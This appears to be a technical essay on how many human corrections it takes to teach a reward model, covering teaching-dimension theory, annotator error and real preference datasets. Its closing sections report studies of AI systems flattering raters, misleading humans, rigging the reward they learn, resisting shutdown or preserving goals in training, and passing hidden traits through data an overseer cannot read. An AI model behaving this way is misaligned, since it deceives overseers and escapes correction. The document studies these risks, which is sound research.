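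A fitted model can be persistent if the overseer wants only the ranking of a finite pool and the penalty is weak enough that the fit satisfies every label it receives. Once she has labelled all the comparisons that border the target's region, the fitted weights must lie in that region, and they stay there when she adds more true labels. But she needs as many different comparisons as she would for a learner that keeps every reward consistent with the labels.

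### Collusion-free counts for rankings of a pool

For linear rewards, a known preference order can considerably reduce the number of corrections needed. In the earlier pool of ten comparisons with two free weights, ten lines divided the plane into 56 regions with an average of 3.57 neighbours. The collusion-free number is at least half that average, or 1.79, so it must be at least 2.

A learner needs only two labels if it prefers regions that reach lower. If we choose an "up" direction so that none of the lines is level, each region either continues downwards forever or has a lowest corner where two lines cross. The learner ranks the regions that continue downwards forever first, then the rest by their lowest corner, from lowest to highest.

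To teach a region with a lowest corner, the overseer labels the two comparisons whose lines cross there. The labels restrict the weights to a wedge with that corner as its lowest point. Every other region in the wedge lies higher, so the learner picks the target. Some regions continue downwards forever. A horizontal line drawn below all the crossings passes through each of these once, in order, like the eleven price thresholds, so one label is enough if the learner prefers those further to the left.

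The collusion-free number for this pool is therefore exactly 2. This is a fifth of the teaching dimension for the arrangement in which one region has ten sides. Ruling out codes does not increase the number of corrections needed here, because ten comparisons provide only 20 single labels, too few for a code to identify each of the 56 regions with one label.

The method also works on the earlier pool of five comparisons, in which an overseer who weighted accuracy, brevity and warmth at 1, 1 and 2 needed four corrections. If the learner assumes as little weight on warmth as the corrections allow, and then as little on brevity, two corrections are enough. One shows that the weight on brevity is above ½, and the other shows that the weight on warmth is above 1. But a learner that assumes as much weight as possible would also fit these two corrections, and it would value warmth far more than the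 overseer does.

Rubinstein and Rubinstein (2009), in *A Geometric Approach to Sample Compression*, study the same sweep from low to high in any number of dimensions. With d free weights and comparisons in general position, d lines, planes or hyperplanes meet at each corner, so d labels are enough. The neighbour bound approaches d as the pool grows, so the collusion-free number for large pools is exactly d, one fewer than the number of features. For ten free weights, a pool of 30 comparisons is large enough, and ten labels then teach any region, although the regions have nearly 19 sides on average.

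Rankings of eight drafts that share no features are harder. Each ranking has seven neighbours, so the neighbour bound gives a lower bound of 3.5, which rounds up to 4. The seven adjacent comparisons give an upper bound of 7. No preference order can reduce this number, because the overseer must distinguish the least preferred ranking from all seven of its neighbours. Another no-clash scheme might reduce it, as one does for three drafts. A code would need four labels, so ruling out codes adds at most three.

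Shared features help here too. In the earlier example of eight cafés on a map, the 351 possible rankings have about 3.5 neighbours on average. The neighbour bound is 2, and the lowest-corner method achieves it.

The table compares the number of labels for the hardest target in each class.

| Reward class | Learner keeps every consistent reward | Best preference order | Best collusion-free scheme |
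|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven price thresholds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one exception in 10,000 situations | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated questions | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Ten comparisons in general position, two free weights | Up to 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranking of three drafts | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranking of eight drafts | 7 | 7 | 4 to 7 |

### Whether the VC dimension is an upper limit

In every row of the table, the collusion-free number is at most the VC dimension. For eight drafts, the VC dimension is 7. *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) explains that it can't be higher because any eight pairs of drafts contain a cycle, so some way of labelling them, such as A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fits no ranking.

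Fallat and colleagues knew of no class that breaks this pattern, but they couldn't prove that none exists. A proof would show that the number of labels a well-matched teacher needs never exceeds a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) described the question as still open in October 2026.

Recursive teaching does not respect this limit. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the recursive teaching dimension is at most

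39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

The collusion-free number is never larger than the recursive teaching dimension, so the same bound applies to it. The bound is very loose when the VC dimension d is small. For d = 2 it gives 150 labels, although Hu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that six are enough. In the worst examples they report, the recursive teaching dimension is only 5/3 of the VC dimension.

The smallest class in which the recursive teaching dimension exceeds the VC dimension is Warmuth's class. It has ten candidates, which label five comparisons arranged in a ring. Five candidates each label a different adjacent pair "better" and the other three comparisons "worse". The other five each label a different adjacent pair and the comparison opposite it "better", and the remaining two "worse". The VC dimension is 2, but the recursive teaching dimension is 3 because any two labels that fit one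 candidate also fit at least one other.

Two labels are still enough for a no-clash scheme. For a candidate with two "better" labels, the teacher gives both. For a candidate with three, she gives the "better" labels on the opposite comparison and on the first member of the pair, going clockwise. Fallat and colleagues prove that one label isn't enough, so the no-clash teaching dimension equals the VC dimension.

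Warmuth's class also exposes an error in Liu and Li (2026), *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, which announced a proof of that bound for all finite classes. Their method uses sets of d labels that fit exactly one candidate, where d is the VC dimension. It assigns those sets to their candidates, removes the candidates, and repeats. Lemma 2 states that every round has at least one such set. Warmuth's class has none even in the first round, because every pair of labels that fits any candidate fits two or three. The method is also a form of recursive teaching, so if it worked, the recursive teaching dimension could never exceed the VC dimension. The theorem may still be true, since Warmuth's class contradicts only the lemma.

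The bound holds for some important families. A maximum class has as many members as its VC dimension allows, and *Unlabeled sample compression schemes and corner peelings for ample and maximum classes* (2018) provides a no-clash scheme that meets the bound for every finite maximum class. It also describes a maximum class with a VC dimension of 3 and a recursive teaching dimension of at least 4, which contradicts an earlier claim, repeated by Hu and colleagues, that the two dimensions are always equal for maximum classes. Linear rewards with comparisons in general position form maximum classes, so the bound on their collusion-free number holds.

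Khazaliya and Kuske add another family, based on planar graphs, which are networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. Each candidate consists of one point and its immediate neighbours, and two labels are always enough. They also prove that any class with at most five candidates needs only one label.

Deciding whether one label is enough is NP-hard even for selections of candidates from these planar graphs, so an overseer with an irregular pool may be unable to compute the exact collusion-free number. She can still get a lower bound by counting neighbours and an upper bound by finding a preference order that the learner follows.

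## Allowing for human error and an unfamiliar learner

The counts so far assume an overseer who never mislabels a comparison, knows the reward she wants to teach, and knows what else the learner might conclude. To teach a ranking of ten drafts that share no features, such an overseer needs nine corrections, one for each pair of adjacent drafts. The same task can take hundreds or thousands of judgements if these assumptions don't hold.

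### Voting on each correction

If each label is wrong a quarter of the time, the chance that all nine are right is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. A learner that discards every reward a label contradicts will therefore very likely discard the right one, and no later correction can restore it.

The usual remedy is to collect several votes on each comparison and keep the majority answer. Let η be the chance that a single vote is wrong, and suppose that η is below one half and the votes are independent. The majority of k votes can fail only if at least half of them are wrong, which means that the share of wrong votes exceeds its expected value by at least 1/2 − η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the average of k independent yes-or-no outcomes exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2kt²). Therefore

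P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − η)²).

The overseer needs all m majorities to be right. The chance that at least one fails is at most m times this bound, so to keep it below δ she needs

k ≥ ln(m/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²).

For nine corrections, 25% errors and 95% overall confidence, m/δ is 9/0.05 = 180. Its logarithm is 5.19 and the denominator is 0.125, which gives 41.5, so she needs 42 votes on each comparison, or 378 in all. The votes per comparison grow slowly with the number of corrections, which appears only inside the logarithm, so ninety corrections would need 60 votes each.

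Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate and is loose for most of them. The exact probabilities show that 23 votes per comparison, or 207 in all, are enough here. She needs even fewer votes on average if she stops voting on a comparison once one answer leads by five. Since a right vote is three times as likely as a wrong one, the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 3⁵), or about 0.4%. This takes an average of about ten votes per comparison, or about 89 for all nine.

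### Near-ties cost the most

Assuming a single error rate for every comparison underestimates how often the overseer will err on the smallest teaching set. That set consists of the comparisons that border the target's region, which tend to be close calls and so are easier to get wrong. In the ranking of ten drafts, they are the pairs with the most similar scores.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse draft 25% of the time when the better one leads by 1.1 points. If the lead is only 0.1 points, they choose the worse draft 47.5% of the time, and the formula gives 4,162 votes for each comparison. Halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

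An overseer who barely prefers draft A to draft B may decide that the label "A beats B" takes too many votes. If she leaves it out, the learner loses both the order of A and B and the conclusion that A beats C, which followed from A over B and B over C. She can replace the omitted label with "A beats C", which needs fewer votes because the gap is wider. Only the order of A and B then remains unknown.

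Majority voting also discards the size of the majority, which is evidence of the gap between the options' scores. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) designed a learner that chooses which of several people to ask, given how often each one makes mistakes. They found that a less reliable person is often more informative, because mistakes show how close the options are. This helps an overseer who wants to teach the scores, but only if the learner knows each person's error rate. If she only wants to teach the ranking, reliable votes are better.

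### How often people disagree

The error rate is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers, but agreement between two votes gives an estimate. Two independent votes agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is A = (1 − η)² + η². Substituting this into the formula for k gives

k ≥ 2 ln(m/δ) / (2A − 1).

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers and then judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases, and in 58.6% of the cases where they had first called one answer only slightly better. Agreement between different people can be lower. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive.

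The table converts these figures into votes for nine corrections at 95% confidence, treating all disagreement as independent error.

| Who judged twice | Agreement | Implied error rate | Votes per correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, all repeated pairs (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 20% | 29 | 261 |
| Same person, slight preferences (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 58.6% | 29% | 61 | 549 |
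| Different people, persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 33% | 87 | 783 |

For other data sets, researchers report kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues and reached a kappa of 0.52. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a much higher weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar of the three to five judgements on each pair and dropping the pairs on which even those three differed widely.

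Dropping contested pairs is common. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators' disagreements cancelled out to no overall preference in 22% of the samples, and the researchers left these out of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard pipeline with three annotators per pair that discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is only 67%, so the pipeline keeps only unanimous pairs. If each annotator erred independently 25% of the time, this rule would discard 56% of the pairs and leave about 3.6% of the remaining labels wrong. The rule makes the data cleaner, but it removes close calls first, and an overseer needs those to fix a whole ranking.

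### Why more votes don't remove a shared bias

Suppose everyone on the panel favours longer answers, and this bias misleads all of them on a quarter of the comparisons and none of them on the rest. Each vote is still wrong a quarter of the time, but the votes on any one comparison are now either all right or all wrong. Forty-two votes are then no more reliable than one, and the chance of getting all nine corrections right is still about 7.5%.

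Even a weak shared bias limits how much voting can reduce error. If any two votes on the same comparison have a correlation of ρ, then k votes average out errors only as well as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 42 votes are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most ten.

Annotators are likely to share biases. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites psychological research in which people with the same evidence reached different conclusions for systematic reasons, such as giving different weights to the same cues. A large panel then reveals its members' typical weights, which may differ from the overseer's. Removing a few careless annotators may not help much either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in a data set of judgements about harm varied continuously across annotators, with no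 separate group of bad ones. To remove a bias towards length, the overseer has to change what annotators see, for instance by showing them answers of equal length.

Test-retest figures don't measure this problem, because a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as agreeing with herself. The implied error rate of 20% therefore leaves out any error that is stable over three days.

### When the overseer cannot state her target

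The overseer can pick out the nine neighbouring pairs only if they already know the ranking. Many overseers can only compare two drafts when they see them.

As with the eight drafts earlier, random order would use most of the pairs even without errors, about 41 of the 45 on average. A learner that chooses its questions would need at least 22 in the worst case, and errors raise that minimum too. The ranking contains 21.8 bits of information, and a vote that is wrong a quarter of the time provides at most 0.19 bits. Any learner that starts out knowing nothing about the ranking therefore needs at least 108 votes on average to find it with 95% confidence, compared with about 89 when the overseer knows which pairs to ask about and stops early.

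For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, work out how much can be learned from comparisons that nobody adapts to earlier answers. They measure the squared error in the predicted difference in reward, averaged over the pairs in the data. With d features and n comparisons, the best achievable error is of order d/n. If only k of the features matter, it falls to the order of

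k log(d/k) / n,

even if nobody knows in advance which features those are. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, the numerator drops from 1,000 to about 46, so the same error takes roughly a twentieth of the comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

Reaching this rate exactly means trying every possible set of ten features, about 2.6 × 10²³ in all. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that its error is of order k log(d)/n, or about 69/n in this example, if the feature differences in the data meet an extra condition. Without that condition, the error bound they prove shrinks only as 1/√n.

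Choosing the questions can help far more when the answers are reliable. With d features, the earlier rates of 1/ε for random labels and log(1/ε) for chosen questions become roughly d/ε and d log(1/ε). But as the learner keeps halving the remaining candidates, it compares outcomes that are closer and closer in reward, and under the Bradley-Terry model the answers approach coin flips. When one outcome leads by 0.01 points, people choose it 50.25% of the time. If the feature differences are bounded, each answer carries a limited amount of information about the weights, so the squared error after n answers can't shrink faster than 1/n, whichever questions the learner asks. Good questions still reduce the number of answers needed by a constant factor, which may be large.

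An overseer who can't give numerical weights to features may still know which ones influenced her. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask her to name those features when she compares two answers. If she prefers one answer and mentions only its accuracy, they infer that the other features didn't matter. They then create new comparisons in which the two answers swap those other features and the label stays the same.

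Suppose the reward is accuracy + x × brevity, and a person prefers an answer with two more points of accuracy and one less point of brevity. Her label implies that x is below 2. If she says that only accuracy mattered, we can infer that she would still prefer that answer if the two answers swapped brevity values, so x is also above −2. With five unmentioned features, one such explanation yields 31 extra comparisons. In experiments on choosing mushrooms and booking flights, this approach needed fewer comparisons than labels alone to reach an accurate reward, and a user study found no significant increase in effort. The inference fails if she forgot to mention a feature that mattered.

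### Teaching a learner whose reward class is unknown

The nine corrections also depend on what the learner assumes. "A beats B" and "B beats C" imply that A beats C only if every candidate is a ranking. A learner that judges each pair separately, without giving each draft a score, could accept both labels and still prefer C to A.

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who knows the target but not the learner's class of candidates. If she has to choose all her examples in advance, she must in general label the whole pool. The proof uses a target that gives every item the same label, as in the earlier case where the default is right in all 10,000 situations. Suppose the learner has only one other candidate, which has an exception in a single situation. The label for that situation rules it out, but a teacher who doesn't know which situation it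 is has to label all 10,000. For the ten drafts, she would have to label all 45 pairs. With an error rate of 25%, the voting formula gives 55 votes per pair, or 2,475 in total.

The teacher can use far fewer examples if she can test the learner between rounds. In each round, the learner presents a model consistent with every label so far, and the teacher checks its predictions on the pool. Every comparison starts with a small weight. The teacher doubles the weights of the comparisons the model gets wrong until they add up to at least 1, and gives the learner a comparison's label when its weight passes a threshold that she drew at random beforehand. Repeated mistakes are therefore the most likely to become teaching examples. If the best teaching set has t examples, the expected number of labels is at most

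(1 + t log₂(2|X|)) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |X| is the size of the pool, |H| is the number of candidates and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a pool of 10,000, a million candidates, t = 2 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 497.

That is far more than two and far less than 10,000, but it counts only the labels the learner receives. To spot the learner's mistakes, the teacher needs the right answer for every comparison in the pool. *Teaching a black-box learner* also proves that she can't avoid this, since any comparison she neither tests nor labels could be the one on which the learner is wrong. The method therefore suits a teacher who can compute the answers, but it saves no work for an overseer who has to judge each pair herself.

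The teacher can make fewer judgements if the learner can report what it is unsure of. In a second method, she goes through the pool in random order and labels only the items for which the learner answers "unknown", which it does whenever its remaining candidates disagree. She doesn't need to know the target, so the method also works for an overseer who can only judge cases. For a price threshold in the middle of 10,000 prices, she would label about 18 on average, compared with at most 14 for binary search and two for a teacher who knows both the threshold and the class. But the learner must report "unknown" correctly, because she would never see a mistake on an item it was wrongly confident about.

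Both methods assume a learner that fits every label. A reward model trained with a strong penalty doesn't, as the earlier example with four corrections showed. Dasgupta's group still tried the testing method on ordinary classifiers, stopping once accuracy was within one percentage point of that achieved by training on the full data. In one test with 4,000 artificial points, the method needed only 19, which it found in five rounds. With 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it needed 4,445, so the savings vary widely with the task.

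The teacher and learner may also describe the same outcomes with different features. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) have the teacher give the learner "exams" to estimate its current state. They prove this can lead to faster learning than ordinary training, but the teacher has to know the learner's training algorithm.

### Letting the learner say what it has understood

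Testing requires the teacher to find out what the learner knows. Mirenzi and Admoni instead have the learner tell the teacher. Their example is a robot that learns to set a table from several family members. On Monday one person teaches it where the utensils go, and on Thursday another corrects the position of the mug. When the first person returns, she teaches it about the mug because she doesn't know that it has already learned this.

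They measure, in bits, how far her picture of the learner has fallen behind. If she missed a correction that ruled out three quarters of the remaining weights, she is two bits behind. A new comparison that she expects to rule out three quarters of the weights may rule out nothing, because those weights are already gone.

Before the teacher's turn, the learner shows her a pair of outcomes and says which one it now believes is better. In a simple version, the learner picks the pair that best summarises its beliefs. In a more elaborate version, it tracks what the teacher probably thinks it knows and picks the pair that corrects her view the most. In a two-weight example where the teacher is two bits behind, the simple version recovers 0.68 bits and the elaborate one recovers both.

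In the simulations with four teachers taking turns, targeted statements reduced the number of comparisons from about 1.1 per feature to 0.95, eliminating about half of the comparisons that turn-taking had added. Summaries helped with ten features, but with 20 or more they did no better than saying nothing.

The human study gave weaker results. Participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Targeted statements brought the robot's final beliefs closer to the true reward than silence or summaries did, but the effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations respectively. When the researchers counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, targeted statements still did better than silence, but not significantly better than summaries.

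The statements in this study were always accurate about the learner's beliefs, and the robot and the participants used the same features to describe the table. Someone overseeing a large reward model can't assume either.

### How many comparisons developers use

Reward models in practice use far more comparisons than any of the worked examples.

| Source | Comparisons | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | People labelled every pair, with at least three judgements each |
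| *EnGRICH* (2026) | About 60,000 | Trains a generative reward model, partly on people's written critiques |
| *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) | 80,000 to over 2.4 million | Range for several widely used models from 2024 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 100,000 to 500,000 | Typical size, at $2 to $5 per human comparison |
| Liu and colleagues | 26 million | Language models and reward models did most of the checking |

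The largest of these data sets, the one behind the Skywork reward models, shows that the number of pairs is a poor guide to how much they improve a model. In tests on an early version, Liu and colleagues found that 290,000 selected pairs, 1.8% of the total, were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. Adding 12 million unselected pairs to the starting data brought no improvement. In one round of selection, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while checking by language models without human examples raised it by 0.1.

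Choosing comparisons while the system trains can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the model wrote sixteen answers, and 100 small networks estimated how likely a person was to prefer each answer over each of the others. The system then requested a comparison of the pair on which the networks' estimates differed most. This rule avoids known near-ties, because the estimates don't differ if every network predicts a 50% chance. For example, when the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two ways of saying "positive".

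With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the performance of standard training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, instead of collecting all the data first. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier methods achieved gains of two to five times. They project a thousandfold gain at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The choices came from a larger reward model that made random Bradley-Terry errors, so the experiment gives little evidence about savings when people share a bias.

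Neither 20,000 nor 26 million is an estimate of a teaching dimension. The totals aren't upper bounds, because the developers stopped when a benchmark score or win rate was high enough, not when only one reward fit the labels. Two reward models with the same win rate can still disagree about many answers. The totals aren't lower bounds either, because nobody who knew the target picked the pairs, and many of the labels may be redundant.

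## When the learner affects its own corrections

In most of the earlier examples, the overseer picked comparisons from a fixed pool. In practice, the system being trained usually produces the outcomes that people compare, as the robots did in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. The learner then influences which corrections it receives, and the collusion-free guarantee holds only partly.

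The reward model learns from the labels, and the policy, such as the language model that writes the answers, learns from the reward model's scores. The Goldman-Mathias condition requires the reward model to be persistent but requires nothing of the policy, although the policy largely determines what the overseer sees. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), one network is both the reward model and the policy.

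### What extra examples cannot do

Suppose the owner of the shopping assistant has taught it a threshold of 9 with her two labels, at prices of 8 and 9. The assistant then proposes ten thousand purchases at prices from 1 to 5, and she truthfully labels buying as better every time. All these labels are consistent with a threshold of 9, so a persistent learner still returns 9.

It makes no difference whether the assistant chose those purchases by accident or to mislead. Either way, it has only added true labels, like the adversary that Zilles and colleagues imagined.

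The guarantee fails if the policy can do more than add true labels, if the learner isn't persistent, or if the choice of examples depends on something other than the target.

| What goes wrong | Which model is responsible |
|---|---|
| A needed comparison never arises | The policy, which didn't produce the outcomes |
| A label is false because an answer swayed the overseer | The policy, whose answer misled her; the reward model then copies the error |
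| Further true examples change the conclusion | The reward model, or the policy if it learns directly from the examples |
| The choice of examples carries a message | The model that selects or labels the data, together with a learner that responds to the choice |

### Comparisons that never arise

If the assistant only ever proposes purchases at prices from 1 to 5, the owner's labels leave six possible thresholds, from 6 to 11. Although the labels are all true, a learner that assumes the highest threshold consistent with them will return 11, which means the assistant should never ask.

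Training can cause this without the policy aiming at it. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and the current reward model scores one of them a point lower. If developers train with the usual penalty at strength β = 0.1, the policy ends up writing the lower-scoring answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less often than the other. If the reward model ranks this pair wrongly, the overseer would have to read about 22,000 answers on average to see the one that reveals the mistake.

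An overseer who knows which comparisons she needs can avoid the problem by writing the missing outcomes herself. If she can only judge what she is shown, she could also ask for answers from the original model, which still produces both outcomes.

### Labels that the policy sways

A false label can be impossible to detect from the labels alone. Suppose the assistant describes a purchase at a price of 9 so attractively that the owner labels buying as better. If she labels the other nine prices correctly, her labels fit a threshold of 10 perfectly. Taking more votes wouldn't help if the same description sways everyone.

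The best-documented case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model was too flattering.

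Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, separate the reward model's part in this from the policy's. The reward model picks up the raters' bias, and the policy then amplifies it. Suppose raters pick an answer that endorses a user's false belief over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the endorsement a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. If the original model endorsed the belief 30% of the time, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the policy now endorses it 76% of the time. (This treats all endorsements as equally good and all corrections as equally good.)

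The effect is much smaller when the original model is confident. The same lead raises an initial rate of 1% to only 7%. But Shapira and colleagues show that endorsements can become more common even if they score lower on average, because strong training gives extra weight to a few answers with very high scores. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

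If the overseer then collects new comparisons from this policy, more of them will contain the kind of answer she misjudges.

The reward is part of the cause. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. With the true reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The imperfect reward produced much larger rises in approval and in how often people accepted wrong work.

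A policy might also change what the overseer wants. Her later labels would then reflect her new preferences instead of her old ones, so it would be unclear which preferences the corrections should teach. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases. Each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

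### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives formal conditions under which an agent can steer the reward it learns. The paper studies a single agent that learns its reward while maximising it.

Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let π be the agent's policy. The learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R, given h. It is unriggable if the expected learned reward function,

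Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h], summed over all histories,

is the same for every policy. The agent can then affect what it learns in a particular case, but it can't push the average in any direction.

The process is uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers facts that its actions don't change. Let μ stand for a possible state of the world. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ), linking each possible world to its correct reward, such that

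P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all worlds.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

In the paper's example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent or the other, so it has two possible actions. The child adopts whichever reward function that parent names. The banker's reward is easy to earn and worth 10, while the doctor's is worth 1. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on how the parents would answer.

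| What the parents would answer | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Banker or doctor, half each | Banker or doctor, half each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with equal chances | Banker or doctor, half each | Banker or doctor, half each | Unriggable but influenceable |
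| The mother always answers banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The middle row is less obvious, because the averages are the same for both actions. But in a world where the mother would answer banker and the father doctor, asking either parent makes that parent's answer certain to be correct. No fixed fact about that world could make both answers correct, so the correct career depends on whom the child asks.

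An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The expected reward function is the same either way, since each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded. The agent should swap, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

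A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right. The child in the last row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. But asking the father would have given 10 points instead of 9 under the banker reward, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward.

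Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated robots on a small grid with the parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor", but a robot that asked neither kept an even mixture of the two rewards. The robot learned to go straight to the money without asking, for an apparent reward of 4.9. Judged by the doctor's reward, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9 by going to the stethoscope. A comparison is missing here too, but this time the robot gains by avoiding the question.

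These definitions connect to the collusion-free condition. If the reward model is persistent and receives the full teaching set whatever the policy does, and every label is true, the learned reward always equals the overseer's target. That target is a fact about the world, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making any process uninfluenceable by using the reward the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, developers could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so. It is difficult, however, to work out what would have happened under the default policy. They concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an overseer who wants to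 keep correcting a system has to accept some risk of rigging.

How much of this applies to ordinary reward models depends on what the policy is trained to maximise. Armstrong's agent maximises the reward it will end up with, so it gains by changing that reward. The usual procedure trains the policy on the current reward model's scores and doesn't directly reward it for changing the next reward model. The policy can still narrow the pool or flatter the raters as a side effect of raising its current score.

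### A learner that does not keep its conclusion

Even correct labels on well-chosen comparisons can do harm if the learner isn't persistent. In the earlier example of a fitted reward, one extra correct label changed the ratio between two weights from 4:3 to 3:1. The problem is less predictable in large language models, where training on one subject can change behaviour on another.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 that turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest. To find more cases, Ye and colleagues searched automatically for data sets that look like ordinary training data but induce an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. The search produced 6,575 such data sets across eight behaviours, each with about 150 examples. Many of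 them also induced the behaviour in models of other sizes and from other developers.

Machine learning researchers were poor at predicting the effect from reading the data. When shown 64 of the data sets, they correctly identified a behaviour that the data set induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%. The 6,575 examples came from a search for side effects, so they don't show how common side effects are in ordinary data.

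These experiments trained models to imitate example answers, not to score comparisons. A reward model is usually a language model with a modified output, which is a reason to expect similar side effects, but the experiments didn't test this. An overseer who adds corrections about tone can't assume that the reward model will retain what it learned earlier about honesty, even if no new label contradicts it.

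A learner might also resist correction deliberately. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of models changing their outputs during training to preserve a goal.

### Choices of data that carry a message

A person and a machine may be unable to share the numbering that a coding trick needs. Two copies of the same network could share a code much more easily because they start with the same internal representations.

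Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They remove any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although it never saw the teacher's instruction or the word.

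Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a network instead of changing all its weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the wording around the numbers. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its opening instruction matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when they removed the instruction. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9%.

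*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of this to training settings. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, the trait passed to students with add-ons of every size and to students whose weights were all trained. Training every weight took far more examples, up to a million. Repeating the same 10,000 sequences forty times worked less well than showing 25,800 different ones twice.

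One explanation in the reply closely resembles a teaching set. At a few positions in the sequences, teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Each of these positions is evidence against some of the other traits, and only the true trait is consistent with all of them. More distinct sequences therefore narrow the possibilities further, while repeating old ones adds nothing. An overseer reading the numbers would not notice that they identify a trait.

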